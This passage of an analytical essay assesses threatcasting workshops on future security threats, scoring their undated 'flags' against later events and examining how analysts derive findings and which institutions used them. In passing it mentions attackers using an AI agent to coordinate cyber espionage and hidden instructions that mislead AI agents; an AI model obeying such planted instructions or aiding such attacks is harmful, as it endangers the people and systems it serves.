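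Johnson lists about two dozen flags from the 2016 workshop, including robots that kill autonomously, a hack of the game Pokémon Go and a global recession. None has a date, and only one has a number, a data breach affecting roughly 150,000 people. Others had wholly or partly occurred before the report came out. Johnson cites the Dallas police's use of a robot to kill a suspect in July 2016 and an official account of Russian election hacking from that December. The recession came in 2020, but a pandemic caused it, and it did not indicate that refrigerators were being hacked.

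Johnson also writes that if an expected flag does not appear, something may be wrong with the imagined future, that future may arrive later, or the flag may no longer be relevant. Each explanation is reasonable, but without a date nobody can say when a flag is late, and with all three available, hardly anything could count as evidence against the story. Johnson acknowledges some of these limits in *Information Disorder Machines*, the report on the 2019 workshop. He writes that how to monitor flags at scale "remains unsolved" and that the choice of flags may be subjective.

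Forecasters give probabilities or dates for defined events so that others can score the forecasts later. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Averaging the scores over many forecasts shows which forecasters are more reliable. Nobody can score a flag that has no date or probability.

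In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose that governments agree in advance on triggers, observable events that would make them reconsider their plans. These triggers are something between a flag and a forecast. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. One trigger is AI systems completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, and another is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

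The second is still hard to apply. Someone has to define "substantially", and the companies best placed to measure it have commercial reasons not to share what they find. But people can debate a 50% threshold, and a government could decide today what to do when AI crosses it. None of Group 1214's flags would have allowed a government to plan its response this way.

Forecasting has its own weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Such a large change in one year does not inspire much confidence in either number, but readers can at least see how far opinion had moved. Sarma and colleagues also note that an official cannot tell from a 20% chance of an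 event whether a given policy would lower it. Threatcasting groups do better here, since they have to connect each threat with an action.

### Is ten years too long for AI?

Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years, and "AI 2027" has a similar timeline. A threatcasting group meeting today would be writing about 2036. If these forecasters are right, its story could be out of date before the analysts finish analyzing it.

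Threatcasting groups also set nearer milestones. The 2016 workshop's plan gave the Army and its partners until 2020 to develop a framework for sharing information about threats and finish a pilot study called "Cyber Citizenship 1.0", and until 2024 to extend cyber drills to megacities. These steps are sensible, but they form a work schedule for the defenders. The Army could have completed every one on time without learning whether the threat was coming faster than expected. Four years may also be too long to wait for the first milestones. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

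The ten-year story still has some use, because the forecasters may be wrong, and even if they are right about the technology, ports and armies could take a decade to adapt to it. But two or three years would be a better horizon for a group interested in AI itself, although participants would then find it harder to forget their current jobs.

### Checking the reports against events

In their 2018 note, Vanatta and Johnson proposed that teams test a workshop's results by asking whether the nearest flag occurred within the timeline they had proposed and, if not, why. Teams should also ask whether any gate that someone tried had the intended effect. A rough version of the first check is now possible, because the period covered by the August 2016 workshop has passed and the period covered by the May 2017 workshop ends in 2027.

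Choosing only the forecasts that came true would bias the check. In 2016, one group set its story at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, about a year before the city was officially named host, but that correct detail is not evidence that the attack in the story will happen. The table therefore includes all three of group 1214's flags, both main threats from the 2016 report, and the central forecast from 2019.

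The comparison is with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by 26 experts from 14 institutions. They looked five to ten years ahead, according to Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*. If they foresaw the same things, a correct threatcasting forecast is weaker evidence for threatcasting in particular.

| Flag or threat | Date | Threshold | By late 2026 | Also in the 2018 report? |
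|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: market forces and public demand speed up AI development | None | None | Yes, but already true in 2017 | Yes, as background |
| Flag: companies match states in space and cyber operations, and drive policy in their place | None | None | Partly | Partly |
| Flag: the host state has money but little technology or regional influence | None | None | Already true of some states in 2017 | No |
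| Threat: attackers use false data and AI as weapons | 2026 | None | AI, yes; false data, on a smaller scale | Yes |
| Threat: efficiency makes automated systems easy to attack | 2026 | None | Attacks, yes, but mostly by another route | Partly |
| Forecast: automated disinformation that adapts to each person at mass scale | 2029 | None | Automation, yes; the rest is unclear | Yes |

The first and third flags could not have served as warnings, because they described conditions that already existed when the group wrote them. The third is part of the story's premise, and Vanatta and Johnson's note misprints it as a gate. The United Arab Emirates has since founded a university devoted to AI and recruited researchers from abroad. This closely resembles the opening of group 1214's story, but it is also an ordinary thing for a rich country to do.

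There is more evidence for the second flag. Private companies now launch most of the world's satellites, and Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted a cyber espionage campaign. Companies also try to shape policy, as Curi reports, but governments still make it. Two fair-minded readers could score this flag differently, and the group gave no way to decide between them.

The 2016 report was most accurate about AI as a weapon. Johnson predicted that an attack would need very little technical expertise. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, says that advances in AI have lowered the barriers to entry for state and criminal attackers. In the campaign that Anthropic disrupted, the attackers used an AI agent to coordinate their work. Curi describes a single hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

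The other half of that threat, false data that misleads automated systems, already existed in 2016. Johnson's example is from 2013, when hackers posted a false report of an attack on the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account and share prices briefly fell by about 1%. Hidden instructions that mislead AI agents are a newer form of this threat, but the mass deaths in the workshop's stories have not happened.

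The second main threat, "Efficiency is easy to hack", is the most original idea in the report. An attacker who knows what a system is optimised for can turn it against its owners, as the terrorists do with the milk. Attackers have disrupted supply chains since the report. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya malware crippled the shipping company Maersk by destroying data on its computers, which didn't require knowing what the logistics software was optimised for.

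The 2019 forecast has three years left. Johnson expected machines that would tailor disinformation to each individual in real time while reaching whole populations. OpenAI reported in 2024 that covert influence campaigns were using its models to write material, so the automation arrived early. Evidence of a system that adapts to each person across a whole country is harder to find. The idea also predates the forecast. Johnson cites a 2017 paper by Matt Chessen, a workshop participant, that described highly personalised propaganda written by machines.

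Other experts were covering much of this ground without using dice. In August, The Washington Times (2017) described a Harvard study that predicted robot assassins and superfast cyberattack machines. The 2016 workshop came before both that study and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which counts in its favour. But other experts had also foreseen everything in the table that clearly came true.

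This small, informal test scored six items in hindsight against one main comparison, so it does not show that the workshops were bad at foresight. None of the six was plainly wrong, but it is hard to see what could have proved most of them wrong. Group 1214 could instead have predicted that a private company would openly carry out a cyberattack abroad on its own authority by the end of 2022. That would have taken a few more minutes, and by 2023 the group could have learned that the prediction was wrong.

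## How findings are produced and which institutions have used them

The analysts who sort the stories from a workshop decide which threats reach the client, but for a long time few people outside the Threatcasting Lab knew how they did it. "For years I would never show my clients how the sausage is made," Johnson told Brown, adding that the clients never cared.

### From 22 stories to three threats

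Vanatta and Johnson write that after the 2017 workshop on weaponised AI, four researchers each spent 30 days studying the raw material alone. For every story, they examined the threat, the gates and flags, and what the attack would need to succeed, and they added details from their own expertise. They did not share their thoughts during this period, so that a dominant personality could not sway the others. They then met for one day to compare results and debate how to group them, and identified the three most interesting threats and three or four broader themes. Over the next 60 days, they researched these ideas, turned stories into full narratives, expanded the recommended actions and wrote the report.

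The month apart is a sensible precaution, because people in a meeting tend to follow whoever speaks first with confidence. But judgement still enters at every stage. The researchers add their own material, so readers can't tell without checking the workbooks whether an idea came from an expert, a participant or an analyst. They also pick threats for being interesting, and an interesting threat may be neither likely nor serious. The theme of AI surveillance and coercion at least drew on many stories, but Vanatta and Johnson give no rule for how many stories make a theme.

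They also do not report how much the four researchers agreed before meeting. If three of them had independently picked AI coercion, a client would have some reason to expect a fifth analyst to pick it too. If only one had, the finding would have come more from a day's debate than from the stories.

### Brown's two cases

Brown was an Army officer who had spent two years as Johnson's apprentice, and the Army Cyber Institute sponsored his doctorate. Johnson sat on his committee, led the analysis in one of his two cases and recommended his colleagues for the other. Brown also states that he assumes from the start that threatcasting works. His dissertation is therefore good evidence of what analysts do, but not independent evidence that they do it well. His ties to Johnson and the Army make his criticisms more convincing, because he had little to gain from them.

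Johnson's process has three rounds, each with its own column in a spreadsheet. The analyst summarises every story, then looks for meaning by grouping similar ideas, and finally looks for novelty, a finding that would surprise the client. One person who followed it still "struggled to reach the same conclusions". The academic literature on threatcasting has also been described as "sparse".

Brown's first case was a workshop for the Army Cyber Institute and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency on attacks that combine cyber weapons with weapons of mass destruction. More than 60 people met in Arizona in February 2020, as a new coronavirus was spreading. Of the 15 stories they wrote in the first round, 11 involved engineered viruses or similar biological threats. The moderators then asked for other weapons in the second round and cyberattacks in the third, and ended up with 44 stories.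 This was reasonable, since the client wanted to hear about every type of weapon. But the number of stories about a threat partly reflects that week's news and the moderators' instructions, so analysts can't use it to measure the danger.

Brown read the stories several times and labelled the ideas he found. In one story, a vaccine meant for humans contaminates fisheries and causes a food shortage in Vietnam. In another, a false alert about a radiological explosion sets off looting in Memphis. Brown called the common pattern "tipping the chain of attack", because a small attack on one part of society spreads to others. Johnson preferred "destabilization". The labels are similar, but Brown's could lead a client to focus on the links between systems, and Johnson's on the attacker's aims. Both phrases appear in the final report, which takes its title from Johnson's.

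For the second case, on extremism in America, Brown led the team and started from a hypothesis instead of letting themes emerge. He proposed that someone dissatisfied with their identity looks for a story that suits them better, and may turn to violence to live up to it. Three analysts coded 52 stories for seven kinds of identity and 16 risk factors for radicalisation. Twelve stories came from an online workshop in October 2020 and 40 from earlier workshops on other subjects. After settling their definitions together and revisiting a couple of difficult stories, the analysts agreed on about 96% of the codes. This high agreement covers only the labels, and the analysts later disagreed about what underlay them.

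The more basic problem is that the stories are fiction. They show how workshop participants imagine extremists, and even careful coding cannot make them evidence about real ones. Brown found few stories in which a character's own past experience made violence seem acceptable, and he took this to suggest that real people who turn to violence as a last resort usually do so for the first time.

"Normative extremism", the finding Brown is proudest of, has even less to do with the stories. The term means attacks on shared norms that may be legal and non-violent. Brown and a colleague, Renny Gleeson, thought of it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, while they were worrying that their recommendations were thin. A diagram from an Australian foundation helped. Brown admits that the idea did not come directly from the data. It may still be a good idea, but clients shouldn't treat it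 as supported by the 52 stories.

### Does it matter that analysts disagree?

Brown was bothered at first that he couldn't match Johnson's conclusions. He came to see the analyst's individuality as "a feature of threatcasting and not a bug", because people with different lives notice different things in the same story. He asks only that analysts make their biases visible.

The book by Johnson and colleagues sets out phases in a strict order, but a fixed sequence of steps can leave the conclusions open. Their chapter on post-analysis includes a section on the "role and art" of the analyst. In the foreword, Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, likens the aim of such training to preparing chefs, not cooks. A client who sees the numbered phases may mistakenly assume that another team would have produced the same findings.

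Brown's defence works well for noticing threats, since four different people will probably spot more threats than one person would. It works less well for choosing between them, because a client who can afford only one gate needs to know whether a second team would have recommended it. The joint meeting also removes many of the differences Brown values before the client can see them. Publishing each analyst's own list beside the agreed findings would preserve those differences with little extra work.

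Brown came close to measuring how often analysts disagree. He gave four analysts, all trained by Johnson, the same three stories about public health after a pandemic. They recorded themselves thinking aloud, and he then interviewed each for about an hour. He describes how they reasoned but does not count how often they reached the same findings. One analyst defined a novel idea as one they had not seen before, and conceded that someone else would already have come across almost all the ideas they found new. That may be why other experts had foreseen so much of what the earlier workshops got right.

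The number of findings may also come from the analysts. The 2017 team chose three threats, and both of Brown's cases ended with three main findings. Brown likes to finish a study by naming its "trinity", or three most important concepts. Three is a convenient number for a busy reader, but each set of stories is unlikely to have contained exactly three findings.

### The comparison with intelligence analysis

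Brown compares post-analysis with a checklist by CIA veteran Richards Heuer for avoiding errors caused by bias. Its six steps are defining the problem, generating hypotheses, collecting information, evaluating the hypotheses, selecting the most likely one and continuing to watch for new information. Brown thinks threatcasting already contains all six.

Some of the steps fit only loosely. Brown concedes that threatcasters don't normally state hypotheses, and finds an implicit one in their choice of experts and participants. But analysts can't reject a hypothesis that hasn't been stated. For the last step, he points to fact-checking and peer review by the workshop's own experts and participants before publication. These reviewers can correct misunderstandings but are unlikely to notice what the whole workshop missed, and the step also requires monitoring after the report is published. Threatcasting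 analysts also work mostly from stories about events that haven't happened, whereas intelligence analysts can weigh hypotheses against reports of real ones.

In his final chapter, Brown lists further limits. Few people have trained in the method, he tried the hypothesis-driven approach only once, and his techniques may help only him. He also writes that there is "simply no way to test" whether one way of coding gets closer to novelty than another, which contradicts his later claim that his own techniques will only improve the analyst's craft.

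Brown is probably too pessimistic about testing. He suggests controlled experiments in which different groups of participants work on the same topic, and the same design would work for analysts. Two teams could receive the same 44 stories and compare their findings. A language model could now serve as a third team for very little money, which would also test Brown's belief that only humans can discover novelty.

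His most important criticism for clients is that participants enjoy inventing the threat and leave too little time for the response, including the gates and flags. The workbooks therefore often lack detail where the client most needs it. One remedy is a second session. After a workshop on information warfare, officers and academics at the Naval Postgraduate School spent a day on just two of the stories. They produced more detailed advice, though some of it was poor. One proposal was for the military to be able to insert an American narrative into any system at any time. The analysts objected that this assumed the American way of life was superior, and that the forces lacked recruits who spoke the necessary languages.

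### Four grades of use

An institution can use threatcasting by taking part in a workshop, paying for or publishing the work, training staff with it, or changing a decision because of it. Only a changed decision shows that the method affected what the institution did.

The US Secret Service has been unusually open about its association with the method. It sponsored a workshop with the Army Cyber Institute and posted the resulting report, *Microtargeting Unmasked* (Lindsay, Brown et al., 2023), on its own website. The table shows the most extensive use of the method that the evidence supports for each institution.

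| Institution | Furthest use described | Who describes it | Decision named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Cyber Institute | Sponsors workshops and publishes graphic novellas to educate Army leaders | Vanatta and Johnson, quoting its director | None |
| Pentagon's Insider Threat office | Trained employees with a novella and asked for more material | Brown | None |
| Air Force Academy | Teaches the method to students | Vanatta and Johnson | None |
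| Secret Service | Jointly sponsored and published a report | Its chief strategy officer, in the foreword | None |
| Cisco | Funded new concepts at an event that used a threat story | Vanatta and Johnson, partly quoting a Cisco director | Yes, but the cause is unclear |
| Intel | Used the method to build better products | Vanatta and Johnson | None, for reasons of secrecy |

Most of this comes from people who run the workshops. Even the Army Cyber Institute's statements are hard to separate from theirs, because Vanatta worked there and Brown was about to join its staff. Brown cites the lab's lasting relationships with the institute, the FBI and the Secret Service as a sign that its methods are critical tools. Repeat business suggests that clients are satisfied, but they can be satisfied with a stimulating two-day workshop without changing anything afterwards.

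The best evidence that threatcasting has changed an institution's decision comes from Cisco. Its innovation lab held an event on digital supply chains with partners including Citibank, Intel and General Electric, using a comic about the refrigerator attack from the 2016 workshop. According to Vanatta and Johnson, five new business or product concepts received funding on the spot. Kate O'Keeffe, who created the lab, said that immersing people in such a future makes it obvious which solutions they need.

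But the lab existed to launch businesses and joint projects within 48 hours, so it would presumably have funded something whatever story it used. Vanatta and Johnson do not describe the five concepts or say whether any would have stopped the attack. O'Keeffe said the lab had invested in six outcomes over its last three events, and only two still existed.

Readers have to take Intel's results on trust because there is no documentation to check. Vanatta and Johnson acknowledge that little documentation exists from private industry, and they offer the fair explanation that companies keep their product plans and patents confidential. The conclusions that organisations do publish can be very broad. APICS, a trade association for supply-chain professionals, used the backcasting phase to choose areas of strategic focus, including urbanisation, Africa, data and "the speed of change".

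### One threat from 2017 to 2023

AI that manipulates one person at a time is the easiest threat to trace from workshop to institution. In the 2017 stories, attackers used AI to stir up vulnerable groups, nudge the behaviour of a whole generation, and commit espionage and crime. The Pentagon's Insider Threat office later trained employees with *Engineering a Traitor*, the novella that grew out of these stories. Brown reports that defence leaders praised it highly. In autumn 2020 the office asked for more training stories, which led to his project on extremism. The finding clearly reached staff outside the lab, but Brown offers no evidence that they became better at spotting a colleague in trouble.

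A two-day workshop in Austin, Texas, examined microtargeting again in November 2022. Lindsay and colleagues define it as collecting and analysing personal data to create highly specific messages. They expect attackers to use it to stigmatise, extort or even help assassinate important people, and to manipulate relatives, friends or business associates if they can't reach the person directly. The participants wrote more than 30 stories, which the analysts reduced to four findings. These concern attacks on leaders, vulnerable populations, the armed forces and police, and figures in business and finance.

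The sponsors had asked how microtargeting might affect their ability to defend the nation, protect its leaders and safeguard the economy, and three of the four findings correspond to those duties. This makes the report easy for the Secret Service to use, but it also suggests that the client's interests shaped the categories at least as much as the stories did. Nine of the 22 listed participants worked for the Secret Service. At least two participants, Christopher Owens of the Secret Service and Greg Lindsay, were also authors, so they helped to analyse a workshop they had taken part in.

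Lindsay and colleagues also list two outliers that didn't fit the main findings. One is that AI will create "tangible new (un)realities". OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the workshop, and the idea soon stopped looking like an outlier. Lindsay and colleagues deserve credit for keeping it, since Brown says analysts often drop ideas that turn up only once or twice.

The authors state in a disclaimer that the views are their own and do not reflect the position of the Secret Service, the Army or the university. Gregory Try, the Secret Service's chief strategy officer, repeats in the foreword that the findings are theirs alone. He calls such reports in general "instrumental" for identifying risks and planning responses, a stronger endorsement than most clients give in public, but he does not commit the Secret Service to any of the recommendations.

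The Secret Service would find it hard to carry out some of the gates alone, such as expanding education and using human rights as a security measure, because these are also jobs for legislators and schools. It could carry out others itself. Lindsay and colleagues suggest training important people and those close to them to recognise a microtargeting attack. If the Secret Service started such a course for the families of the people it protects, and cited the workshop as the reason, that would be a changed decision. Try could not have reported one in his foreword, because the report had only just come out.
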